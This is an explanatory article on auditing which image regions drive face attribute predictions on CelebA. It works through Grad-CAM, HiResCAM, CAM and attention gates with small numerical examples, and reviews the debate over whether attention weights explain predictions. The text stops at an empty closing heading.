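# Auditing which image regions drive face attribute predictions, and the limits of attention as an explanation

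## Face attribute classifiers and the question an audit of image regions asks

A face attribute classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a face and gives a yes-or-no prediction for each of a fixed set of attributes, such as whether the person is smiling, wears eyeglasses or has blond hair. Most of these classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs, and nobody specifies what a smile looks like or where on the face to find one. An audit of image regions tries to recover that information after training. The auditor computes a map, which is a grid of numbers showing how important each part of the photograph is to the prediction, and compares it with the part of the face that a person would expect to determine the answer.

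The best-known case concerns lipstick. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Directing DNNs Attention for Facial Attribution Classification using Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, examined a classifier for the attribute Wearing_Lipstick that agreed with the labels on 92.90% of test images. Their maps highlighted the mouth, but also the eyes and eyebrows, probably because people in the photographs who wear lipstick usually wear other make-up too. Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, had already found the same problem more directly. When they masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, the lipstick score hardly changed. Their network's error on lipstick was 8.1%, lower than its average of 11.1% across attributes, yet lipstick ranked among the worst four attributes on their measure of bias in the network's internal features.

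Whether relying on indirect cues is a fault depends on what the classifier is for. In celebrity photographs, eye make-up is good evidence of lipstick, and Zhang and colleagues hesitate to call every indirect cue, such as rosy cheeks, an error. But errors are more common on faces that break the pattern. Yang and colleagues' classifier was right on 98.06% of faces with both lipstick and heavy make-up, and on 82.17% of those with lipstick but no heavy make-up.

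### From photograph to score

The last step of a classifier produces one number per attribute, the logit. It can take any value, and the higher it is, the stronger the "yes". To turn the logit f(x) of an image x into a probability, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, use the standard logistic formula:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x)))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 4 gives 0.982 and a logit of 6 gives 0.998. Because the curve is nearly flat at the top, a test that alters the image and measures the change in probability can understate a loss of evidence. For example, hiding the mouth could lower the logit from 6 to 4, but the probability would drop by less than two percentage points.

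The steps before the logit depend on the type of network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels under it by its learned weights and adds up the results, and the grid of these sums is a feature map. A layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, which the next layer's filters take as input. The maps usually shrink in later layers. In a sign-language classifier described in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), a late layer works on a 14×14 grid in which each cell corresponds to a square of 16×16 pixels, so a map from that layer can pick out the hand but not the edges of single fingers. Lips pose the same difficulty. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) advises auditors to enlarge the test photographs, for example to 512×512 pixels, where the network's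 design allows it, because a larger image gives a finer grid. Even then, a cell gives only a rough location, because its value also depends on pixels well outside its square.

A vision transformer first cuts the photograph into square patches. The common model ViT-B/16 uses 16×16-pixel patches, and *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) gives the resulting grid as 14×14, or 196 patches. The model converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Many transformers add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and compute the logits from it at the end. In every layer, each token receives information from all the tokens, including itself, in proportions set by the self-attention weights. After several layers, a token that began as a patch of upper lip also carries information from the rest of the face.

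### CelebA, its labels and its masks

Almost all the experiments on face attributes use one dataset, CelebA, which Liu and colleagues released with their paper. It holds 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) misprints the number of images as 2,022,599. A professional labelling company assigned the labels, and little else about the process is public. Each label applies to a whole image. Nobody marked where the lipstick is, for example, so training rewards any feature that predicts the label, wherever it is on the face.

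One of the 40 labels is Male, and most fairness research on CelebA treats it as the protected attribute, the property whose influence on other predictions is being audited. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, point out that it records how an outside labeller classified a face from its appearance. It is not evidence of biological sex or gender identity. They also found that Wearing_Lipstick has a correlation of 0.802 with Heavy_Makeup, the strongest positive correlation between any two of the 39 attributes they compared, and of −0.789 with Male. A network that has learned to detect one of the three can therefore make a good guess at the other two with little further learning.

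Some labels are also unreliable. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 images. The two agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 of the 40 attributes.

| Attribute | Images out of 1,000 on which the two people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 |
| Male | 23 |
| Blond_Hair | 101 |
| Wearing_Lipstick | 133 |
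| Smiling | 141 |
| High_Cheekbones | 512 |

The figure for High_Cheekbones is at chance level. Even when people agree on an attribute, the dataset's labels for it can be poor. Two people can agree well on who is bald, yet Wu and colleagues judged 43.4% of a sample of CelebA's positive Bald labels to be wrong. A manual re-check in *MAAD-Face* (2020) put CelebA's overall label accuracy at about 85%, though this figure is only indicative.

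In the lipstick row, two people looking at the same cropped faces agreed 87% of the time, yet Liu and colleagues' network matched CelebA's lipstick labels 93% of the time. If the original labellers judged lipstick partly from the rest of the make-up, a network that did the same would match their labels well. None of these papers tested that explanation, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the labels as a record of what is on the lips.

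An auditor needs outlines of the parts of the face to compare a map with them. *MaskGAN* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2019) provides these outlines for 30,000 CelebA images in the CelebAMask-HQ dataset. Annotators drew the masks by hand at 512×512 pixels in 19 classes, including skin, nose, eyes, eyebrows, lips, hair, hat, eyeglasses and earrings. Where something covered part of a feature, they inferred the hidden part and included it in the mask, so the mask of an eye may include pixels that show hair. For photographs outside this set, a segmentation model has to generate the masks, and Sarridis and colleagues use one.

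Not every attribute has an expected region. Lipstick should be on the mouth, but youth has no particular place on a face. Liu and colleagues found that the important regions for Young, Male and Attractive were spread widely. Serianni and colleagues restricted their comparison with masks to 17 attributes that have a directly matching mask.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

A shortcut is a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Eye make-up, for example, is a shortcut for Wearing_Lipstick. The same feature can be legitimate for one classifier and a shortcut for another. Lipstick is legitimate evidence for Wearing_Lipstick, but Sarridis and colleagues built a gender classifier that relied on it as a shortcut, and a strong response at the mouth was a sign of that fault.

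Ordinary test accuracy is a poor way to detect shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same coincidental correlations, so a classifier that exploits them keeps scoring well until it is tested on photographs from another source.

A stricter measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of images the classifier handles worst. With Blond_Hair as the target and Male as the protected attribute, there are four groups (blond or not, labelled male or not), and the worst is typically blond men. According to *SpurLens* (2025), conventionally trained classifiers often get fewer than half of these images right, whereas Qwen2-VL, a general model that takes both images and text, exceeds 96% without any training on the task. Many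 of Qwen2-VL's disagreements with the labels involve hair whose colour people also find ambiguous, so a low score on this group can partly reflect bad labels.

Worst-group accuracy shows that a classifier does badly on a group, but not which visual feature is responsible. Serianni and colleagues illustrate this with Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which waterbirds mostly appear over water. A classifier that does badly on landbirds over water may be responding to the whole background or to one object in it, such as a boat. It may even be correctly using the bird, but failing because landbirds over water tend to be in flight and look smaller. These problems can all produce the same accuracy, but they need different fixes. Faces are harder because "male" is not itself a visual feature. A hair-colour classifier with a gender gap could be using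 hair length, the jaw, make-up or several of these at once. In CelebA, Serianni and colleagues found no strong link between an attribute's worst-group accuracy and how well its map matched the expected region. Lipstick, for example, had fairly good worst-group accuracy, but its map matched the expected region poorly.

### Three things called attention maps

Unlike accuracy, a map can indicate which image regions drive a prediction. But papers use the term "attention map" for three different things, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

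In some convolutional networks, "attention" means learned gates. A side branch computes a grid of numbers, and the network multiplies its feature maps by them so that features in some places count for more than features elsewhere. The Attention Branch Network, a 2018 design by Fukui and colleagues, works this way. In a vision transformer, the term usually refers to self-attention weights, often those with which the class token draws on each patch. Elsewhere it means a saliency map, which an outside method computes from a trained model. Grad-CAM is the usual choice for faces. It adds up a layer's feature maps, weighting each by its average gradient for the chosen output, which measures how strongly small changes in that feature map would move the logit. Serianni and colleagues call their Grad-CAM maps attention maps throughout, although they audit ordinary convolutional networks without self-attention.

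Gates and self-attention weights are part of the classifier's computation, so changing them may change the logit, whereas computing a saliency map does not affect the prediction. Researchers have nevertheless disputed for years whether attention weights explain a prediction. A transformer with 40 attribute outputs and one class token has a single set of self-attention weights for all the attributes, so the raw weights yield the same map for lipstick as for eyeglasses. Such a map is class-agnostic, while Grad-CAM produces a class-specific map by starting from one chosen logit.

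### Faithful and plausible maps

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They were writing about language models, but the same distinction applies to image models.

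When Zhang and colleagues covered the mouth, the classifier's lipstick score hardly changed. A heat map for this classifier that highlighted only the lips would look right but misrepresent the model, so it would be plausible without being faithful. A map that highlighted the eye make-up might well be faithful, even though it would look like a malfunction. Plausible but unfaithful maps are a practical concern in medicine. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that a heat map may line up neatly with a lesion even though altering the lesion has little effect on the prediction.

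Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and ask for evidence of how faithful a map is for a given model and kind of input.

The overlap between a map and the expected region cannot by itself show whether the classifier relies on that region, because it measures agreement with a human expectation, which is a form of plausibility. Low overlap can mean either that the classifier relies on a shortcut or that the map misrepresents a classifier that works properly. When overlap is high, the map may still match the expected region even though the classifier relies on something else.

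The auditor first computes a saliency map for each test image or, if the network has attention weights, decides whether those can serve instead. Region masks turn each map into numbers, such as the average importance of the mouth. The auditor then averages these numbers over many faces, since single maps can mislead, and compares attributes and groups of people. Sarridis and colleagues, for example, show six maps from one biased gender classifier that differ in how much weight falls on the mouth. The auditor next checks the maps themselves. One way is to hide or edit the regions that a map ranks highest and see whether the logit moves. Another is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on what the network learned. If the evidence still points to a shortcut, the developer can retrain the classifier, but the audit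 must then start again with new maps, because the existing ones describe the old network.

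## Computing a map for a convolutional network

Grad-CAM, the usual method for faces, generalises an older method called class activation mapping (CAM). CAM's arithmetic is simpler, which makes it easier to see why a sum of feature maps reveals anything about a prediction.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed CAM for convolutional networks that end with global average pooling and a single final layer. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps, also known as channels. Global average pooling averages each channel over all its cells, which leaves one number per channel. The final layer multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the logit.

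Let A_k(i, j) be the activation of channel k in row i and column j, meaning the number in that cell. Let w_k be the channel's weight and Z the number of cells in the grid. Ignoring a constant called the bias, the logit s is

s = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) · Σ_ij A_k(i, j)

Swapping the order of the two sums does not change the total:

s = (1/Z) · Σ_ij M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j)

The grid M is the class activation map. The logit is the average of its cells, so M(i, j) measures exactly how much cell (i, j) raises or lowers the logit.

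Suppose a lipstick classifier has two grid cells, the upper and lower halves of the face, and two channels. One channel responds to strong colour and has weight 2. The other responds to bare skin and has weight −1. On a face with lipstick, the colour channel is (1, 5) and the skin channel is (4, 2), with the upper half written first. Both channels average 3, so the logit is 2 × 3 − 1 × 3 = 3. The map is 2 × (1, 5) − (4, 2) = (−2, 8), and its average equals the logit. The evidence for lipstick comes from the lower half of the face, and the upper half counts slightly against it.

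Many networks of the time instead ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. To use CAM on them, Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers, add pooling and retrain, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two points on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet, an older network, lost much more. Its error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and it took two extra convolutional layers to bring it back to 44.9%. A developer who starts from scratch can choose an ending that works with CAM. Mahbub, Sarkar and Chellappa (2018), in *Segment-based Methods for Facial Attribute Detection from Partial Faces*, did so with a CelebA network for partly hidden faces, in part so that CAM could show where the network detected each attribute.

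### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients in place of the final layer's weights. Gradients can be computed for any convolutional network, so the network no longer needs a special ending. The method has four steps.

1. Choose a logit s and compute its gradient for every cell of every channel, ∂s/∂A_k(i, j). This is the rate at which the logit would change if the activation in that cell rose slightly.
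2. Average the gradients within each channel to get one weight per channel: α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂s/∂A_k(i, j).
3. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the channels together: Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j).
4. Replace every negative value with zero, an operation called ReLU.

For display, software usually rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and stretches it over the photograph.

In the two-cell example, each cell has a weight of ½ in its channel's average. The gradient is therefore 2 × ½ = 1 in both cells of the colour channel and −½ in both cells of the skin channel, and averaging doesn't change these values. The weighted sum is (1, 5) − ½ × (4, 2) = (−1, 4), which step 4 turns into (0, 4). The weighted sum equals the class activation map divided by the number of cells, two. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM before step 4 equals CAM up to a constant factor for every network with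 the ending that CAM requires.

They include step 4 because negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog's pixels may count against "cat", so a map for "cat" should leave them out. They tested this on ImageNet by drawing a box around the bright part of each map and comparing it with a box that people had drawn around the object. Without step 4, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. However, the test measures how well the maps locate objects, not how well they show what the network used. A picture of a face usually has no second object that could explain a negative value, and step 4 causes problems for yes-or-no attributes.

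### What averaging the gradients can hide

In the example, averaging the gradients changed nothing because both cells of a channel had the same gradient. The gradients can differ in some networks that skip pooling and give the final layer a separate weight for every cell of every channel. A channel can then count in favour of the attribute in one place and against it in another.

If a single channel has activations (3, 1) and gradients (1, −1), the average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by zero and shows nothing. Multiplying cell by cell gives (3, −1), which means the first cell raised the logit by 3 and the second lowered it by 1. Grad-CAM can also highlight a cell that contributed nothing. With activations (2, 2) and gradients (2, 0), the average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM shows (2, 2), while the cell-by-cell product is (4, 0).

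Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, turned this product into a method of its own. HiResCAM skips the averaging and computes

H(i, j) = Σ_k ∂s/∂A_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j)

If the network has just one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, the gradient in each cell equals the weight that the final layer applies there. The cells of H then add up to the logit, apart from the bias, so the map shows exactly how much each grid cell contributes to the logit. It does not show how much of a cell's value comes from pixels outside the cell's own square of the image.

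To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from two common networks and trained them on photographs of 20 kinds of object. HiResCAM's distance from the locations the network used was always zero, as the proof already guaranteed. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the kind of object.

A more informative experiment asked online workers to compare 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had produced each map. For most kinds of object, they judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of answers rated the Grad-CAM map as bigger and 14% the HiResCAM map, but for potted plants the figures were 22% for Grad-CAM and 68% for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better overall with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. An auditor who chose a method by how sensible its maps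 looked would therefore tend to choose Grad-CAM, even though it departs from the network's own arithmetic.

For many face classifiers, the choice between CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM makes no difference. Draelos and Carin prove that the three give identical maps at the last convolutional layer, once rescaled, if the network ends the way CAM requires. The standard forms of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, three widely used families of network, all do. Serianni and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for CelebA but replaced its final layer with two fully connected layers, so the proof doesn't cover it. The pooling still comes before those layers, so all cells of a channel share one gradient and averaging loses no information. But the cells are no longer guaranteed to add up to the logit, because the computation after the pooling is more complicated than a single weighted sum.

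### Faces without the attribute

Standard Grad-CAM computes a map from one logit and deletes the negative values, so the map shows only evidence for that logit's class. When a classifier has a separate logit for each category, such as "cat" and "dog", evidence against "cat" can still appear as evidence for "dog" in the "dog" map. A yes-or-no face attribute has only one logit, so the map shows only evidence that the attribute is present, even when the classifier predicts that it is absent.

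The two-cell classifier shows how misleading this can be. The table adds a second face, without lipstick, whose colour channel is (0, 2) and whose skin channel is (6, 2).

| | Face with lipstick | Face without lipstick |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | −2 |
| Weighted sum before step 4 (upper, lower) | (−1, 4) | (−3, 1) |
| Standard Grad-CAM, rescaled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Grad-CAM of the absolute logit, rescaled | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

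Standard Grad-CAM gives the same map for both faces. On the second face, bare skin in the upper half decided the answer, but step 4 deletes that evidence. Only a trace of colour around the mouth remains, and rescaling makes it as bright as the strong evidence on the first face.

Serianni and colleagues fix this by taking the gradient of the absolute value of the logit, |s|. They argue that a yes-or-no classifier behaves like one with two outputs, s and −s, because the logistic function converts s to the probability of "present" and −s to the probability of "absent". The classifier predicts the class with the larger output, and that output equals |s|.

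The fix changes the map only when the logit is negative. Every gradient then changes sign, and step 4 keeps exactly the cells it would otherwise have deleted, so the map of a face without lipstick shows the evidence that there is no lipstick. Selvaraju and colleagues had used the same reversal of gradients to find regions that count against a chosen class, but as an extra kind of explanation, not a correction for yes-or-no outputs. They also tried taking the absolute value of each gradient separately. This instead gives every channel a positive weight, so the map mixes evidence for and against the attribute.

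With this fix, the maps show evidence for "yes" on some faces and for "no" on others, so an average over all faces mixes the two, and it is safer to average each group separately. When the logit is close to zero, a tiny change in the photograph can reverse the answer and replace the map with its opposite. Some "no" answers don't come from any region of the image. If no relevant channel responds, a negative bias is enough to produce a "no", and the map is blank or contains only faint noise that rescaling makes visible.

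### The coarse grid and larger photographs

All of these maps have the resolution of the layer they come from. A ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its input five times, so a photograph of 224×224 pixels becomes a grid of 7×7 cells, and a mouth may fill only one or two of them. Software usually enlarges the grid by interpolating smoothly between cells, so the soft edges of a patch of colour carry no information about the network. The low resolution affects thin objects most. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that even a 14×14 grid was too coarse to pick out bicycles, and the frames of eyeglasses pose a similar problem. To compare a map with region masks, Serianni and colleagues shrink the masks to the size of the grid instead of enlarging the map.

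Sarridis and colleagues advise enlarging the test photographs. This gives a finer map because the network's layers shrink any input by the same factor. At 512×512 pixels, the same ResNet-50 produces a 16×16 grid. Each cell still corresponds to 32×32 pixels, but now covers about a sixteenth of the picture's width instead of a seventh. The network can process larger photographs because pooling reduces a grid of any size to one number per channel, whereas a network with a separate weight for every cell can only process the size it was built for.

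Enlarging a photograph adds no detail and can change the prediction. Eyes and lips become more than twice as large in pixels as in the training images, so the filters may respond to them differently. An auditor should therefore check that the logits stay roughly the same after enlargement. If they don't, the finer map explains a prediction that the classifier would not make in normal use.

The network itself can also produce a finer grid. Zhou and colleagues removed the last few layers of GoogLeNet, added a new one and retrained it, which raised the map's resolution from 7×7 to 14×14. The error in locating objects fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, while the error in naming them rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. Taking the map from an earlier layer avoids retraining, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the earlier the layer, the less well its map located objects. Gradients in earlier layers also vary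 from cell to cell within a channel, so averaging them can again distort the map.

### Gates trained into the network

A popular design for learned gates is the Convolutional Block Attention Module, which Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, built as a small unit to insert into existing networks. It first multiplies each whole channel by a weight between 0 and 1. A spatial gate then gives every cell a weight in the same range. To compute it, the module takes the average and the maximum of all channels in each cell, which produces two grids. A 7×7 filter slides over the two grids together, and the logistic function σ, the same curve that turns a logit into a probability, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

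G = σ( f_7×7 [ average over channels of F ; maximum over channels of F ] )

Here F is the features after the channel weighting, and f_7×7 is the filter. The network then multiplies every channel of F by the gate G, so a gate value of 0.2 shrinks all the features in a cell to a fifth of their size.

G has three limitations as a map of importance. Its formula does not include the network's output, so the map is class-agnostic, like raw self-attention weights. Woo and colleagues also insert the module into every block, so a ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks, produces 16 such maps. Finally, an open gate only lets features through, and later layers may discard those features or count them against the attribute.

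The accuracy figures also suggest that the spatial gate plays a modest part. On ImageNet, channel weighting alone lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 24.56% to 22.80%, and adding the spatial gate lowered it to 22.66%. To see which regions mattered for a class, Woo and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on the finished network instead of displaying the gates.

*Attention Branch Network* (Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that comes closer to what a face audit needs, because it produces a separate 14×14 map for each attribute. After the early layers, the network splits into two branches. The attention branch, modelled on CAM, computes one grid per attribute and averages it to make its own prediction. The same grid, scaled to between 0 and 1, then gates the features that enter the perception branch, which makes the final prediction. Training penalises the errors of both branches,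 which directly encourages the attention branch to respond where it detects evidence of the attribute.

How to read such a map depends on how the network applies it. Fukui and colleagues give two formulas for the gated features, where g stands for the features and M for the map:

g′ = M · g  or  g′ = (1 + M) · g

The first formula removes the features of a cell whose map value is 0. The second leaves them unchanged and doubles the features of a cell whose value is 1. If two cells have map values of 0.1 and 0.9, the brighter cell is weighted nine times as heavily as the darker one under the first formula, but less than twice as heavily under the second. Under the second formula, a dark area can therefore still strongly influence the prediction. Fukui and colleagues name the second formula as their default, but the paper's equations for several attributes use the first, so a reader of the face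 maps cannot be sure what a dark area means.

In 2018 the design averaged 91.07% accuracy over the 40 CelebA attributes, 0.38 percentage points above a plain ResNet101, and it improved on that network for 27 attributes. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and it concerns accuracy rather than explanation. Fukui and colleagues judged the face maps by eye, from pictures that highlighted mouths, eyes, beards and hair for the matching attributes, and did not score them against region masks. Such pictures show only that the maps look plausible. The gain in accuracy could have come from the additional branch and its training signal even if the maps were poor guides to the final prediction.

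### Choosing a map

An auditor who receives a finished classifier cannot add a gate to it, since that would mean training and auditing a different network. Grad-CAM needs no retraining and produces a map from one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Grad-CAM is the natural choice for a network that pools before its final layers, since HiResCAM would give the same result. If the audit includes faces without the attribute, the absolute value of the logit is the better starting point for the backward pass.

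HiResCAM is preferable when the network skips pooling and has a single fully connected layer, because only HiResCAM is exact in that case. If several fully connected layers follow without pooling, neither method is guaranteed to be exact. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with that guarantee, and they advise developers of sensitive applications to choose a network with simple final layers.

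A map without a guarantee can still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network with several fully connected layers to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network reached only 82% accuracy on a test set with a more even gender balance, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy rose to 90%. The improvement supports their diagnosis of a gender shortcut, but it is weaker evidence that the maps highlighted the regions the network used, because more balanced training pictures would have raised accuracy whichever gendered feature the network was using.

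For a developer still designing the classifier, the Attention Branch Network has the advantage of producing a map for every attribute during each prediction, without gradients. CBAM offers better accuracy with little extra computation, but its gates cannot replace a class-specific map. Researchers still apply separate explanation methods to networks with CBAM. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) used Grad-CAM to explain one that classifies defects on semiconductor wafers. They argue that faithfulness depends on the network and on how the test alters the image, as well as on the map method.

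## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

A network with attention computes a weight for each location in the image every time it makes a prediction. An auditor could display those weights instead of using Grad-CAM. This would save effort and might seem more direct, since the weights are part of the network's own computation. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether the weights explain the prediction. Most of their evidence comes from text classifiers, but the basic difficulty is arithmetical and applies to faces too.

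### Why a large weight can contribute nothing

An attention layer gives each place i a weight α_i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Each place also has a value v_i, which the network computes from the features there. The layer's output is the weighted sum

o = Σ_i α_i · v_i

Suppose an attention layer covers three regions, the eyes, the mouth and the background, with weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and values (9, 9, 0). The output is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.8. A heat map of the weights would be brightest over the background, which has 80% of the weight but contributes nothing to the output. Trained transformers often contain attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the weight regardless of what the image shows.

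The weights can also change without affecting the output. The eyes and the mouth have equal values, so (0.05, 0.15, 0.8) and (0.15, 0.05, 0.8) both give 1.8, although one map gives more weight to the mouth and the other to the eyes.

The weight on the background still affects the output, because it reduces the weight left for the face. If a test removes the background and rescales the other two weights to add up to 1, they become 0.5 each and the output rises from 1.8 to 9. If the test removes the background without rescaling, the output stays at 1.8. Most of the removal experiments below rescale, so their measures of importance include this dilution.

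In real networks the values are lists of numbers, and further layers process the output. When only one linear layer follows, an exact breakdown is still possible. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, write the logit as

s = Σ_i α_i · p_i

where p_i is the logit that the classifier would produce if place i had all the weight. The product α_i · p_i is then the contribution of place i, much as each cell of a class activation map contributes to the logit. A display of α_i alone leaves out half of the product.

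### The case against attention weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested text models on tasks such as judging film reviews, identifying diagnoses from hospital notes and answering questions. The main models used a recurrent encoder, which reads the words in sequence, both forwards and backwards, and produces a hidden state for each word. The attention layer averages the hidden states using its weights, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

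They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. These measures included the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed, and leave-one-out, which deletes the word and records how much the prediction changes. They compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

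On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings order roughly two in three pairs of words the same way, compared with one in two by chance. Across all datasets, the averages for gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. They were much higher with a simple averaging encoder, which processes each word without its neighbours: about 0.65 on IMDB and between 0.48 and 0.84 overall.

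Part of that better agreement follows from the set-up. When each hidden state depends on one word and the weights stay fixed, the gradient for a word contains its attention weight as a factor, so the two tend to rise together. Leave-one-out has no such built-in link, but it also agreed better with attention in the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace also considered whether many unimportant words might be lowering τ artificially. Noise from those words should have affected every comparison, but gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

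They also expected different weights to lead to different predictions. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when a single word held most of the original weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights came close to its maximum of 0.69. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was almost the same.

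Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving the attention weights changed those predictions considerably, probably because a few words are almost conclusive evidence of the disease.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The part of the model that computes the attention weights is trained together with the rest, but Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one wrong. The model reduces an IMDB review, which averages 179 words, to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result.

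They proposed four tests and ran them on the same kind of recurrent model. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a model detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The maximum is 1.

The simplest test is to train a model whose attention weights are all equal. On two news datasets, this lowered F1 only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because shuffling attention weights shows little when a model performs almost as well without learned ones. They kept the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, as a borderline case.

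Another test measures how much attention weights vary between models that differ only in their random starting point. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight such models. On SST, the weights were similar across them. On hospital notes of patients without diabetes, the weights already varied widely, which makes the extreme alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less striking.

A third test transfers the recurrent model's attention weights to a simpler model, which processes each word separately and must use those weights to combine the results. If the weights mark informative words, they should help the simpler model too.

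For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete rival model, or adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. It minimised

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

ŷ_a and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the original, and TVD is the distance between them. KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much that difference counts. On IMDB, one adversary had an F1 of 0.905 against the original's 0.902, although the average divergence between their weights was 0.615. But Jain and Wallace's separate search for each text had found more extreme weights for the same change in predictions, so it exaggerated how freely a real model's weights can vary.

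The table also shows what happened when the simpler model had to use an adversary's weights.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
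| Word by word, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the recurrent model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On SST and IMDB, it performed worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain something meaningful that an adversary cannot easily reproduce.

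### Removing the places with the most weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer itself, which is an easier task than identifying the important words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and ran the final layer again.

Removing the single input with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but the effect was often tiny. In models that applied attention to a document's sentences, of which there were usually ten or fewer, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of documents.

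They then removed inputs one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. In the three-place example, the gradients are the values (9, 9, 0). Ranking by weight would remove the background first, while ranking by gradient or by the product would remove it last.

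Removing inputs in order of attention weight changed the predicted class with fewer removals than removing them at random, but it often took many more removals than using gradients. In every model with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Using the attention weight together with the gradient was only slightly better than using the gradient alone. In models that applied attention to individual words, the class often changed only after a large share of several hundred words had been removed, including many with very small weights.

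### Which arguments hold up

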